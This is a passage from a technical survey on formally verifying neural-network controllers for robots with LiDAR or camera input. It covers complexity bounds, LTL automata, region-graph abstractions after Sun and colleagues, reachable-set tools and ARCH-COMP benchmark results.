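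*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general bound. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units, the number of linear pieces grows no faster than n to the power h·d. For two layers of 64 units, that is 64⁴ with two inputs and 64⁴⁸ with 24 free readings. The second number is larger than 2¹²⁸, so the bound does not help there. If the heading also varies, the straight lines become curved surfaces and the bound does not apply directly, but the heading still adds far fewer cases than 24 free readings do.

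### Branching over time

In the closed loop, each starting state has exactly one run, so branching appears only when a verifier works with cells or other sets of states. A TurtleBot moves at most 2.2 cm per step, so robots that start in the same 5 cm cell often end up in different cells. If they spread over two cells in each of x, y and θ, the cell has eight successors, and 300 such steps give 8³⁰⁰ paths, about 10²⁷¹.

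Most of these paths pass through the same cells, though, so a method that records only which cells the robot can reach stores at most 691,200 of them. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) contrasts this kind of finite abstraction, which can cover runs of unlimited length, with unrolling the loop for a fixed number of steps. Unrolling a 128-unit controller for 300 steps produces 38,400 ReLU units.

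A set of states can also split when the controller chooses from a list of commands. With five turn rates, one set can become five after one step and almost 10 million after ten. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) limits how many sets its algorithm keeps at each step. A sound method cannot drop the excess sets, so it has to merge some of them into coarser over-approximations.

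### The memory a formula needs

To check a requirement about time, a verifier has to remember part of what has already happened. For LTL, the usual tool is a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the propositions true at each step of a run. It accepts the run if it can visit one of its "accepting" states infinitely often. For F facing, two states are enough:

- waiting: the automaton starts here and stays until it reads a step at which facing is true, then moves to done
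- done: the automaton stays here forever, and this state is accepting

The verifier then combines the automaton with the model of the robot. In the product that Tumova and colleagues define, each state is a pair (s, q) of a robot state and an automaton state. The product has a transition from (s, q) to (s′, q′) if the robot can move from s to s′ and the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads the propositions true in s.

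Suppose the robot's heading is 12°, 7°, 3°, 8° and then 12° again. The pairs are (12°, waiting), (7°, waiting), (3°, waiting), (8°, done) and (12°, done). 12° appears in two pairs because the robot faced the door in between. Each of the 691,200 cells can be paired with either "waiting" or "done", which gives 1,382,400 pairs.

F facing fails if some run stays in "waiting" forever. There are finitely many pairs, so such a run must eventually repeat one. The verifier therefore searches for a cycle of waiting pairs that the robot can reach from a permitted start. If no such cycle exists, the property holds.

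Coarse cells can create cycles in the model that no real robot follows. A robot that turns at 0.3 radians per second turns 1.7° per step, so some robots in a 5° cell are still in it one step later. The model therefore needs a transition from the cell to itself, and one of its runs stays there forever. Every real robot leaves within three steps, but the verifier cannot prove F facing from this model alone. Smaller cells can help, but they make the model larger.

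Longer formulas need more memory. To check that the robot visits ten places in any order, the automaton has to track which ones the robot has visited. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, which makes about 708 million pairs. A 20 s deadline needs a counter of about 200 steps, which makes roughly 140 million pairs. Tumova and colleagues note that the automaton's size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but is usually much smaller in practice.

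### Why verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete

A problem with many cases can still be easy if an algorithm can skip nearly all of them. For ReLU networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within other linear limits. An example is whether any input with a front reading of at most 0.5 m produces a speed of at least 0.01 m/s. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

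A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here, "yes" means that the network breaks a rule, and the certificate is the on/off pattern. The network is linear for a given pattern, so standard methods quickly find a matching input if there is one. Nobody knows of an equally short certificate for every network that obeys its rule.

"Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − c stands for "not c", and

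1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

equals 1 if at least one of p, q and r is 1, and 0 if none is. Other units ensure that the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. A method that was fast for every ReLU network would therefore also be fast for every 3SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

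The theorem describes how the worst case grows with network size, so it does not settle whether a particular 128-unit controller is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. Splitting on every unit would have produced up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, but their solver could ignore many of the units.

Having few inputs also helps if the network has few layers. Froese and colleagues show that, when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the time needed to check every linear piece grows only polynomially with the network's width. The exponent grows with both numbers, and no method does much better in the worst case, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time. A shallow network and a known map would therefore make the robot in the room easier to verify.

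### Why reachability is undecidable

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, study systems that switch between finitely many modes, each with its own law of motion. They prove that it is undecidable whether such a system can reach a given set of states, even if its only continuous variables are clocks and a single stopwatch that can pause.

An algorithm exists for a class of systems in which, among other conditions, a variable must be reset whenever the law for its rate of change switches. A robot does not meet this condition, because when it turns, its x-coordinate starts to change at a different rate but continues from its old value.

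*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves a similar result for ReLU controllers. In the proof, the robot's state is just three numbers, and the network's output becomes the next state. The network imitates a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line of its program if a counter is zero. The three numbers are the current line and the two counters, and each step of the loop executes one line. Such machines can run any computer program. No algorithm can therefore always determine whether the loop reaches the "stop" line, because it would solve the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable.

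No sound verifier can therefore give a definite answer for every possible loop, though particular loops can be easy. For ω = −0.5 sin θ with no forward motion, a short calculation shows which starting states reach the goal orientation. The proof relies on counters that can grow forever, which a robot's position in a room cannot do. Bounding the position does not alone avoid the problem, because older constructions that Schilling and Zimmermann cite fit unlimited computation into numbers between 0 and 1. But those numbers need arbitrarily many exact digits, and no physical robot depends on its position that precisely.

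The method in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) allows for small errors and limits both the length of a run and the number of mode switches. Because of this, it always finishes with one of two answers, even for models with sines and cosines. "Safe" is exact. "δ-unsafe" means that the system would break the rule if the numbers in its model changed by at most δ. With δ set to 1 cm, a robot that keeps its distance from the walls with only 1 mm to spare may be reported as δ-unsafe, which is a reasonable warning.

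Some results need no time limit. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) prove in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* that if a system can reach a goal robustly, meaning that sufficiently small changes make no difference, then a computer can find a proof that it can. This helps with goals such as reaching an orientation, but it does not give the same assurance for staying clear of the walls forever.

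### What each method avoids

Each of the main methods avoids some sources of growth and leaves others:

| Method | Growth it avoids | Growth that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Finite model of a known room | free scans, separate paths over time | cells, formula memory |
| Reachable sets over a fixed time | a grid over the whole room | uncertain rays and ReLU units at each step |
| Invariants and similar proofs for runs of any length | time steps | dimensions of the state, ReLU units |
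| Network-only rules without a map | positions, walls, time steps | free scans, ReLU units |
| Simulation | all of it, by checking only some runs | untested cases, so no proof |

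## How can a known room be turned into a finite model and searched?

With a map of the room, one can replace the closed loop's infinitely many states with a finite graph and search the whole graph. Sun and colleagues worked out how to do this for a robot whose neural network receives LiDAR scans, publishing a preprint in 2018 and the conference version in 2019. In a 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Systems*, Sun calls the method the first framework of its kind.

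The method computes a set of starting states from which the robot never hits a wall or an obstacle. It only works if the LiDAR never turns, so the example changes here from a TurtleBot to a small drone. The drone always points at the door's wall (θ = 0) and can fly in any direction without turning. Its state is just its position p = (x, y), and its command u consists of a forward speed and a sideways speed:

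x′ = x + 0.1 · v_forward,  y′ = y + 0.1 · v_sideways

### Cutting the floor into regions

A ray at φ = 36.9° (cos φ = 0.8, sin φ = 0.6) hits the door's wall, x = 6, from some positions and the long wall, y = 4, from others. The border between these two sets consists of the positions from which the ray hits the corner (6, 4) exactly. They lie on the line 3x − 4y = 2, which runs backwards along the ray from the corner to (0.67, 0).

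Below this line, the ray hits the door's wall after r = (6 − x)/0.8 metres. Sun and colleagues convert each distance r into the pair (r cos φ, r sin φ), the offset from the robot to the point that the ray hits. Here the pair is

(6 − x, 4.5 − 0.75x) below the line, and ((16 − 4y)/3, 4 − y) above it.

Both are affine functions of the position, meaning a constant plus fixed multiples of x and y. At (3, 1), for example, the offset is (3, 2.25), so the reading is 3.75 m.

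The same holds for any straight wall. If the wall is the line n·z = c and the ray has direction e, the reading is

r = (c − n·p)/(n·e)

The position p appears only in the numerator. The denominator depends on the ray's direction, so it stays constant as long as the LiDAR keeps its heading. If the LiDAR turned, the formula would divide by a changing quantity and would no longer be affine.

The algorithm draws such a line for every ray and every corner, including the corners of furniture, and ends each line at the first obstacle it meets. The lines cut the floor into polygons, which Sun and colleagues call imaging-adapted. Within one polygon, each ray always hits the same wall, so the whole scan is an affine function d = P·p + Q.

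With eight rays 45° apart in the empty room, four rays are parallel to walls and need no line, and the other four produce one line each. These four lines cross at four points and cut the floor into nine regions, because the number of regions in an empty room is one plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings. With 24 rays 15° apart, there are 20 lines and at most 171 regions.

For a map with eight corners, such as a rectangular room with one rectangular obstacle, Sun and colleagues obtained 111 regions with eight rays. With 12 corners and 298 rays, they obtained 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. The number of regions grows roughly with the square of the number of rays, not exponentially as they write. With 12 corners, increasing the rays from 120 to 298, a factor of 2.5, multiplies the regions by 6.1, which is close to 2.5². Growth is at most quadratic because each ray adds at most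 one line per corner, and the number of crossings grows at most with the square of the number of lines.

If the robot's state also includes its speed, the method divides the speeds into equal intervals and pairs each region with each interval.

### Can the drone get from one region to another?

The regions become the nodes of a graph. There is an edge from region R to region R′ if at least one position in R leads to a position in R′ one step later. To find out, the method collects everything that would have to be true of such a step:

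- p lies in R, and the next position p′ lies in R′.
- The motion is linear: p′ = A·p + B·u.
- The scan is d = P·p + Q, with the P and Q of region R.
- Each ReLU unit is either on, so that its output equals its weighted input and is at least zero, or off, so that its output is zero and its weighted input is negative.
- The last layer turns the units' outputs into the command u.

Everything in this list is linear except the choice between on and off. Satisfiability modulo convex programming (SMC) therefore divides the work between two solvers. A Boolean solver picks an on/off pattern without considering the numbers, and a convex solver checks whether the remaining linear conditions have a solution. If they do, the edge exists. Otherwise, the convex solver returns a minimal set of conditions that contradict each other, and the Boolean solver rules out every pattern that contains this contradiction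 before picking the next one.

The toy controller with four ReLU units shows how this works, if its second output now sets the sideways speed instead of the turn rate. Its three rays are parallel to walls, so the whole room is a single region. This is too coarse to prove anything, but any piece of an imaging-adapted region is also imaging-adapted, so one can cut the room further into strips:

- strip 1: x from 0.3 to 5
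- strip 2: x from 5 to 5.4
- strip 3: x from 5.4 to 5.6
- strip 4: x from 5.6 to 5.7
- collision zone: x above 5.7, less than 0.3 m from the door's wall

(A position on a border between two strips belongs to the higher-numbered one.) The front reading is 6 − x, so h₃ = max(0, x − 5) and h₄ = max(0, x − 5.5). Can the drone get from strip 3 to strip 4 in one step? There are 16 on/off patterns, but three contradictions rule them all out:

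1. If h₃ is off, x is below 5, but strip 3 starts at 5.4. This excludes eight patterns.
2. If h₃ is on and h₄ is off, x is below 5.5 and the next position is x′ = 0.96x + 0.22, which is also below 5.5. Strip 4 starts at 5.6. This excludes four more.
3. If both are on, the forward speed is zero and the drone stays in strip 3. This excludes the last four.

The units h₁ and h₂ affect only the sideways speed, so they do not appear in any of the contradictions, and each contradiction excludes several patterns at once.

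The first contradiction doesn't involve the destination, so it applies to every edge that leaves strip 3. Sun and colleagues collect all contradictions of this type for each region in advance, a step they call pre-processing. This is how they found that only 11 of the 2³² patterns were possible for their 32-unit network. (The 32 probably include two output units, because a network with two layers of 40 appears in their results as 82. In that case there were 2³⁰ patterns to begin with, about 1.1 billion.)

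A second shortcut uses a coarser partition, drawn with only a few of the rays. If the robot cannot get from a region to one of the large blocks, it cannot get to any of the regions inside that block.

### Working backwards from collisions

Once the graph is complete, the search for safe starts is simple. The algorithm marks every region that contains a collision. It then marks every region with an edge to a marked region, and repeats this until nothing changes:

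U₀ = regions that contain a collision,  Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ Pre(Uₖ)

where Pre(U) is the set of regions with an edge into U. There are finitely many regions, so the process must stop. The final set is a fixed point, since another round would add nothing. All unmarked regions are safe starts.

In the toy example, strip 1 has an edge to strip 2, and strip 2 has one to strip 3. Strips 3 and 4 lead only to themselves. No edge enters the collision zone, so the drone never gets too close to the door's wall from any of these strips, however long it flies. (Sideways, it always moves towards the middle of the room.)

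A wind that can push the drone up to 5 mm per step towards the door's wall adds one more bounded variable to the linear conditions. A drone at the far end of strip 4 can now enter the collision zone, so the first round marks strip 4. The next three rounds mark strips 3, 2 and 1, and no safe start remains. This result is correct, because the controller stops the drone at x = 5.5 and never backs it away, so a steady wind carries it to the wall. Removing h₄ from the controller makes the drone fly backwards whenever x exceeds 5.5. From strip 4, it can then get no further than 0.96 · 5.7 + 0.22 + 0.005 = 5.697, so every start is safe again.

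The proof carries over from the graph to the drone because of a simulation relation. This is a relation Q between states and regions with two properties:

1. Every state s is related to at least one region.
2. If s is related to R and the closed loop moves from s to s′, the graph has an edge from R to some region R′ that is related to s′.

Here, Q relates each state to the region that contains it. Applying the second property repeatedly shows that every run of the closed loop follows some path in the graph. So if no path from R reaches a collision, no run from R does.

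The computed set may leave out some safe starting positions. The model has an edge from one region to another if even one position in the first can make the step. This makes the method sound, but it also means that a single bad position can mark a whole region as unsafe. The method also checks positions only at the sampling times, so a fast drone could in principle pass through a thin obstacle between two samples. Widening the obstacles on the map would prevent this.

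### How long the computation takes

The table shows some of the times Sun and colleagues measured on an ordinary Intel Core i7 processor. The last two columns give the time to check for an edge, with and without the contradictions from pre-processing.

| Hidden layers | Units in total | Feasible patterns | Pre-processing of one region | Edge check with | Edge check without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
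| 1 | 102 | 68 | 43 s | 7.2 s | over 1 h |
| 2 | 22 | 3 | 1.3 s | 0.1 s | 16 s |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 293 s | 11 s | over 1 h |
| 2 | 182 | 152 | 12,533 s | 194 s | over 1 h |
| 3 | 32 | 5 | 5.7 s | 0.4 s | 389 s |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 12,620 s | 59 s | over 1 h |

They tested 17 networks this way. Only three of the checks finished within an hour without the stored contradictions, but all 17 finished with them, most in less than 20 seconds. These times exclude the pre-processing, which takes over three hours per region for the largest networks. The pre-processing is worthwhile because all the edges that leave a region can use the same contradictions.

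Pre-processing time depends on a network's depth as well as its size. The two networks with 102 units have a similar number of feasible patterns, but the one with two layers took seven times as long to pre-process. Sun and colleagues say this is because a contradiction in an early layer excludes more patterns than one in a later layer.

A network with two layers of 64 units, like the one in Yang and colleagues' TurtleBot study, would fall in size between two networks that took 739 and 2,098 seconds to pre-process one region. If every region took that long, pre-processing would take between one and three days for 111 regions and between three and ten years for 142,487 regions. The actual time may be much shorter, because computers can process regions in parallel and smaller regions tend to have fewer feasible patterns.

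Finding the edges also takes a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues' algorithm examines pairs of regions, so the number of network analyses grows at most quadratically with the number of regions, not exponentially as they write. There are about 12,300 pairs for 111 regions and 20 billion for 142,487. The large blocks eliminate many of these pairs, and a drone that moves 2 cm per step can reach only nearby regions.

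The experiments measure the partition, the pre-processing and the edge checks separately. They do not include a finished set of safe starts for any room, so it remains unclear how well the whole method works on a realistic map.

### Which robots and requirements it covers

The robot's motion has to be linear. Some robots with nonlinear motion qualify after a change of variables, but the LiDAR's heading must stay constant, which rules out the task of turning to the door.

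The method requires exact LiDAR readings. Sun and colleagues note in the conference version that it could include bounded noise, but they don't test this. They also don't analyse the solver's rounding errors, so their soundness proof applies only to exact arithmetic.

One could extend the method to a turning robot by dividing the headings into narrow slices. If the heading is known to within half a degree, the ray from the first example has an angle between 36.4° and 37.4°, and its reading lies between about 1.242 · (6 − x) and 1.258 · (6 − x). Both bounds are affine, so the convex solver could use them in place of the exact formula. The motion can be bounded the same way, because v · cos θ lies between two fixed multiples of v. The model would need 360 slices instead of one heading, and it would contain extra edges that no real robot follows, especially near the lines where a ray passes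 from one wall to another.

### Why "eventually" is harder to prove

A simulation relation can be used to prove more than collision avoidance. Every run follows some path in the graph, so an LTL formula that holds on all infinite paths also holds on all runs. This requires only that each proposition be either true throughout a region or false throughout it, which can be ensured by cutting the regions along the lines where a proposition's truth value changes. The result covers F facing and FG facing.

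Coarse regions can create false cycles in the model, which no real robot follows. Any false cycle outside the goal blocks a proof that the robot eventually reaches the goal, whereas a false path affects a proof of collision avoidance only if it leads to a collision.

For example, let the drone fly to its left, towards y = 4, at a constant 0.1 m/s. Its forward speed is 0.05 · (right reading − left reading), which equals 0.1 · (y − 2). The goal is to reach y ≥ 3.5, and the drone starts with x between 1.8 and 4.5, so that it stays clear of the short walls. Three regions cover the floor:

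- A: x below 3 and y below 3.5
- B: x at least 3 and y below 3.5
- C: y at least 3.5 (the goal)

When y is below 2, the drone flies backwards and may cross from B to A. When y is above 2, it flies forwards and may cross from A to B. The graph therefore has edges in both directions between A and B, so it contains the path A, B, A, B, …, which never reaches C. No real drone follows this path, because its y-coordinate grows by 1 cm per step and it reaches C within 320 steps from any start with y ≥ 0.3. On the way, it crosses between A and B at most once in each direction.

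The usual remedy is refinement, which means cutting the regions that make up the false cycle into smaller ones. Here, a cut along y = 2 is enough to break it. Every edge between two different regions now leads forwards in the order

B-low → A-low → A-high → B-high → C

although a drone may skip some of them. The cycle between A and B is gone.

Each region still has an edge to itself because the drone takes many steps to cross it. Cutting the regions removes these edges only if the pieces are so thin that every step leaves them. Here that takes 320 layers, each 1 cm thick. Every path then moves up one layer per step and reaches C within 320 steps. Alternatively, we can keep the large regions and prove separately that the drone cannot stay in any of them forever, for instance because y grows by at least 1 cm per step. Such ranking arguments also work for runs of any length.

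As printed, Sun and colleagues' algorithm could not prove "eventually" even with the thin layers. It starts with an edge between every pair of regions and from each region to itself, then removes the edges it finds impossible. It only tests edges to blocks that don't contain the starting region, so the self-edges always remain. They don't affect safety proofs, because a self-edge cannot lead to a collision. Testing each region against itself would be a simple fix.

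Refinement cannot remove a cycle that a real robot follows. For example, under the turning rule ω = −0.5 sin θ, a robot with heading θ = 180° never turns, so the slice of headings that contains 180° keeps its self-edge however narrow the slice is.

### What followed

Sun's dissertation presents the LiDAR method with full proofs but keeps the fixed heading and the restriction to collisions. Other chapters cover building controllers that meet a temporal-logic requirement from the outset. One resulting tool, NNSynth, trains a network and uses its commands to guide a search through a finite model. In one test, a simulated robot on a 20 m by 20 m floor had 16 steps to reach a goal without entering an obstacle, despite random disturbances to its motion. The model had 1,600 cells and 441 possible commands, of which NNSynth considered only 100 per cell. NNSynth found a controller with an average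 success probability of 96% in 49 seconds. An existing tool, AMYTISS, took 108 seconds and reached 93%.

These probabilities apply to the finite model. A theorem in the dissertation bounds their difference from the true probabilities by the product of the grid size, the number of steps, the floor area and a Lipschitz constant for the disturbance. The constant is about 0.15 here, so the bound is about 0.5 × 16 × 400 × 0.15 = 480. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the bound gives no information at this resolution.

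A later method from the same research group, *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022), allows an angle to change. It verifies an aircraft that lands using a camera, with varying pitch and nonlinear motion. The camera image shows only the two edges of the runway, in black and white, at 16 × 16 pixels. The method uses the places where the ends of the runway appear in the image as coordinates, instead of the aircraft's position. In these coordinates the image is a piecewise linear function, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry write as a ReLU network with hand-set weights. This network needs 68 units per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 in total. Joined to the controller, it forms one large network that an ordinary network verifier can check.

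They also reverse the order, first building a finite model with 4,096 cells and finding how much the command may vary within a cell before the requirement fails. The network verifier then checks, cell by cell, that the command never varies by more than that. Building and searching the model took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each amount of variation they tried. The network check took 76 seconds per cell on average, so checking all the cells would take about 86 hours.

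Santa Cruz and Shoukry state their theorem for LTL in general, and one of their example formulas requires the aircraft to land eventually. But in their experiment they check only a safety property, that the aircraft avoids an unsafe region, and they search the model for just 20 steps, or 2 seconds of flight. The landing they show as an illustration takes about 1,000 steps.

Most cameras see more than two lines, and no exact formula describes their images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) therefore trains a second network to produce the image for each state. It joins this network to the controller, finds the commands the controller could give in each cell of a grid of states, and searches for paths to unsafe cells. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that such learned camera models have only been tested on samples, with no guarantee that they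 match the real camera.

More recent learned models are designed to suit verification better. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, the model's image only has to draw nearly the same command from the controller as the camera's image does, so the two don't have to match pixel by pixel. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds a random input that represents conditions such as lighting and weather, so one state can produce many different images.

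## How can every trajectory be bounded over a fixed time?

The region graph covers a whole room, but only for a LiDAR that never turns. Reachability analysis allows the robot to turn and needs no grid. It starts from a small set of states R₀ and computes a set R₁ that contains every state the robot can be in one step later. From R₁ it computes R₂, and so on until the deadline. If none of these sets comes too close to a wall, no run from R₀ does by the deadline. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish these forward sets from backward ones, which contain the states that lead to a target.

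### One step with a box

The toy controller with three rays shows how a single step works. In the first example, the robot stood exactly at (5.4, 1) with a heading of 36.9°. Now suppose we know x and y only to within 2 cm and the heading to within 1°. The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for each quantity in turn:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | 5.38 m, 0.98 m | 5.42 m, 1.02 m |
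| heading | 35.9° | 37.9° |
| left reading | 3.677 m | 3.826 m |
| front reading | 0.716 m | 0.785 m |
| right reading | 0.945 m | 1.058 m |
| speed v | 0.086 m/s | 0.114 m/s |
| turn rate ω | 0.524 rad/s | 0.576 rad/s |
| next x, y | 5.387 m, 0.985 m | 5.429 m, 1.027 m |
| next heading | 38.9° | 41.2° |

The front reading, for example, is (6 − x)/cos θ. It is smallest at x = 5.42 with a heading of 35.9° and largest at x = 5.38 with a heading of 37.9°. The last two rows form the box for the next step. (A sound tool also rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so that the computer's own rounding cannot lose a state.)

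### Why the boxes grow

The range of headings has grown from 2° to 2.3°. This growth is real, because a robot that points further left also measures more free space there and turns faster.

The box is now 4.2 cm wide in x, but the true range has shrunk from 4 cm to 3.9 cm, because robots closer to the wall drive more slowly. The box grew because the calculation combined the largest x with the highest speed, although no robot in the box has both.

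Over many steps, this can make a proof fail. For example, the robot drives along the centre line y = 2, straight at the door, starting between x = 5.20 and x = 5.21. Its next position is x′ = 0.96x + 0.22, so the true range shrinks by 4% per step and the robot never passes x = 5.5. But the box grows by 4% per step, and after 5.1 s it is 7.4 cm wide, while the true range is about 1 mm wide. After 12 s the box extends to within 0.3 m of the door's wall, and the verifier must return "unknown".

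The remedy is to record how the quantities depend on each other. We can write the start as x = 5.205 + 0.005ε, where ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The speed is then v = 0.118 − 0.002ε, with the same ε, and the next position is

x′ = x + 0.1 · v = 5.2168 + 0.0048ε

The two ε terms partly cancel, and the range shrinks as it should.

A ReLU unit that may be on or off needs an extra term. Suppose the front reading lies between 0.4 m and 0.6 m, so that the input z of h₄ = max(0, z) lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Then h₄ lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.05, and the tool can replace h₄ with 0.5z + 0.025 + 0.025ε′, where ε′ is a new unknown. Or it can treat "on" and "off" as separate cases, which is exact but may double the number of sets.

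Current tools differ mainly in the shapes they use for these sets. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe five of them, which took part in an annual friendly competition for verifying closed loops with neural networks:

| Shape | How it describes a set | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Box | a range for each quantity | immrax |
| Zonotope | a centre plus fixed vectors, each times its own ε | JuliaReach, for the network |
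| Star set | like a zonotope, but with linear conditions on the unknowns | NNV |
| Polynomial zonotope | also allows powers and products of the ε's | CORA |
| Taylor model | a polynomial plus a small error range | CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, for the motion |

### Rays that graze a wall

LiDAR also makes trajectories harder to bound, because a small rotation greatly changes the length of a ray that hits a wall at a grazing angle. That length is D/cos β, where D is the perpendicular distance to the wall and β is the ray's angle from the perpendicular.

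If a robot is 0.5 m from a long wall and its heading is off by up to 1° either way, a ray pointed straight at the wall reads between 0.5000 m and 0.5001 m. A ray 80° from that direction reads between 2.62 m and 3.20 m. Each reading is the distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the ray's angle, and Ivanov and colleagues name this division as one reason reachable sets are hard to compute for their racing car. The car's readings stop at 5 m, which at least limits the range of possible values for a single ray.

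Bounding each ray separately makes this worse. For example, if two rays lie at 80° on either side of the perpendicular, turning the robot lengthens one and shortens the other, so their readings sum to between 5.76 m and 5.82 m. Separate ranges would allow any sum from 5.24 m to 6.39 m. A controller that compares or averages such rays would then seem far less predictable than it is.

Here, too, it helps to let the bounds depend on the state. Between 79° and 81°, the reading stays within about 3 cm of a linear function of the angle, so the tool can use that function with a 3 cm error instead of a 58 cm range. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) do this for cameras in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They bound each pixel above and below by linear functions of the state, pass these bounds through the controller and the motion, and obtain sound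 reachable sets for standard test problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. LiDAR readings should be easier because there are fewer of them and each has an explicit formula.

### Splitting the starting set

If the sets still grow too much, the tool can divide R₀ into pieces and verify each one. The pieces together cover every starting state, so the proof remains sound.

Splitting works well because the error of a straight-line bound shrinks with the square of the width. For the ray at 80°, halving the heading range reduces the error from about 3 cm to 0.7 cm. With smaller pieces, fewer ReLU units could be either active or inactive, and fewer rays could hit either of two walls. The drawback is the number of pieces, since halving the ranges of x, y and θ five times each produces 32,768 boxes.

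### Between two commands

A strict proof also has to cover the curved path that the robot takes within each 0.1 s step. After a time t,

x(t) = x + v·t·cos θ − ½·v·ω·t²·sin θ + error

where the error is at most v·ω²·t³/6. At a TurtleBot's top speed and top turn rate, the error after 0.1 s is at most 0.3 mm. Leaving out the t² term, as the simple motion model does, would make it about 3 mm, or nearly a metre after 300 steps if the errors all added up. A Taylor model consists of such a polynomial and its error range. Letting t run over the whole step gives a tube that contains all the positions in between, so a tool such as Flow* can check the distance to the walls at every moment.

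Whether a controller meets its specification can also depend on its timing. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, in which three tools proved that a network brings a pendulum into a given range of angles in time, assuming that the network holds each command for 0.05 s. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum fails to meet the requirement from one of its starting states.

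### A racing car with 21 rays

Ivanov and colleagues' racing car (preprint 2019, final version 2020) is the classic test of these methods on raw LiDAR scans. The car drives through hallways with 90° right turns at up to about 2.4 m/s. A neural network controls only the steering, which it updates ten times a second.

The networks have two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. They use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU because the verification tool Verisig works with smooth units. For a fixed input z, y(t) = tanh(t·z) starts at 0, satisfies dy/dt = z(1 − y²) and equals tanh(z) at t = 1. Verisig can therefore turn the network into a system of differential equations, join it to the model of the car and pass the combined system to Flow*. Ivanov and colleagues could not express the LiDAR model in any of the other tools available at the time.

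The car starts somewhere in a 20 cm wide range in the middle of a hallway and drives for 7 s, which takes it round one corner. It must never come within 0.3 m of a wall. Verisig split the range into pieces 0.5 cm wide, then 0.2 cm and 0.1 cm if the proof failed:

| Rays | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 10 verified, 2 not finished |
| 41 | 2 | 1 verified except for 2 of its 100 pieces, 1 not finished |
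| 61 | 2 | neither finished |

Even with only 21 of the sensor's 1,081 rays, the slowest network took an average of 6.4 hours per piece. Its 40 pieces required more than ten days of computing in total for 7 s of driving, although an 80-core machine could work on them in parallel.

Ivanov and colleagues write that the network accounted for roughly 10% of the verification time, though their figures range from 5% to 20% depending on the network. The rest was spent on the car's motion and the LiDAR model. The 2019 preprint describes the LiDAR model as the harder of the two, but the published version omits that remark, and the figures don't give separate times for the two.

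Ivanov and colleagues expect the number of cases to grow exponentially as rays are added, but the measured numbers show little sign of this. The verified networks with 21 rays averaged between 1.3 and 3.0 cases, and the one with 41 rays averaged 2.1. The runs that never finished may have had many more.

Later work on the same car does not use fuller scans. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) both use 21 rays. The 2025 study has a larger, convolutional network that estimates the car's position relative to a planned path. It uses a statistical method to bound the network's errors from samples with a chosen probability, rather than bounding the network's output for every scan, and computes reachable sets for the rest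 of the loop.

### What current tools can do

None of the competition's 12 test problems includes LiDAR. The controllers have at most 12 inputs and five hidden layers, with fewer than a thousand units, and the tools can be fast within those limits.

The "unicycle" problem is the closest to turning towards a door. A robot with a 500-unit network starts about 10.5 m from its goal, if we read the problem's units as metres. Within 10 s it has to arrive, slow down and have a heading within 3.4° of the goal orientation. The start box is small, 5 cm wide in x and y and 0.6° in heading. In another problem, a robot has to drive round an obstacle. Two networks of the same size control it, one from ordinary training and one whose training used whole sets of inputs to make it less sensitive to small changes. Sasaki and colleagues report these times, all measured on the same hardware:

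| Problem | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Obstacle, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Obstacle, ordinary training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not verified |

CORA verified the robustly trained network about 180 times faster than the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach had to split the start set into 640 pieces for the ordinary network but only 25 for the robust one. How a controller is trained can therefore matter more than the choice of tool.

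Long runs remain difficult. In the cart-pole problem, the controller acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, or 500 steps. Only CORA verified it, and only after shrinking the start set to 40% of its width in each dimension. The robot in the room needs 300 steps, far more than any problem in the table. Progress has also slowed. In 2026, the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became two to three times faster on several of them.

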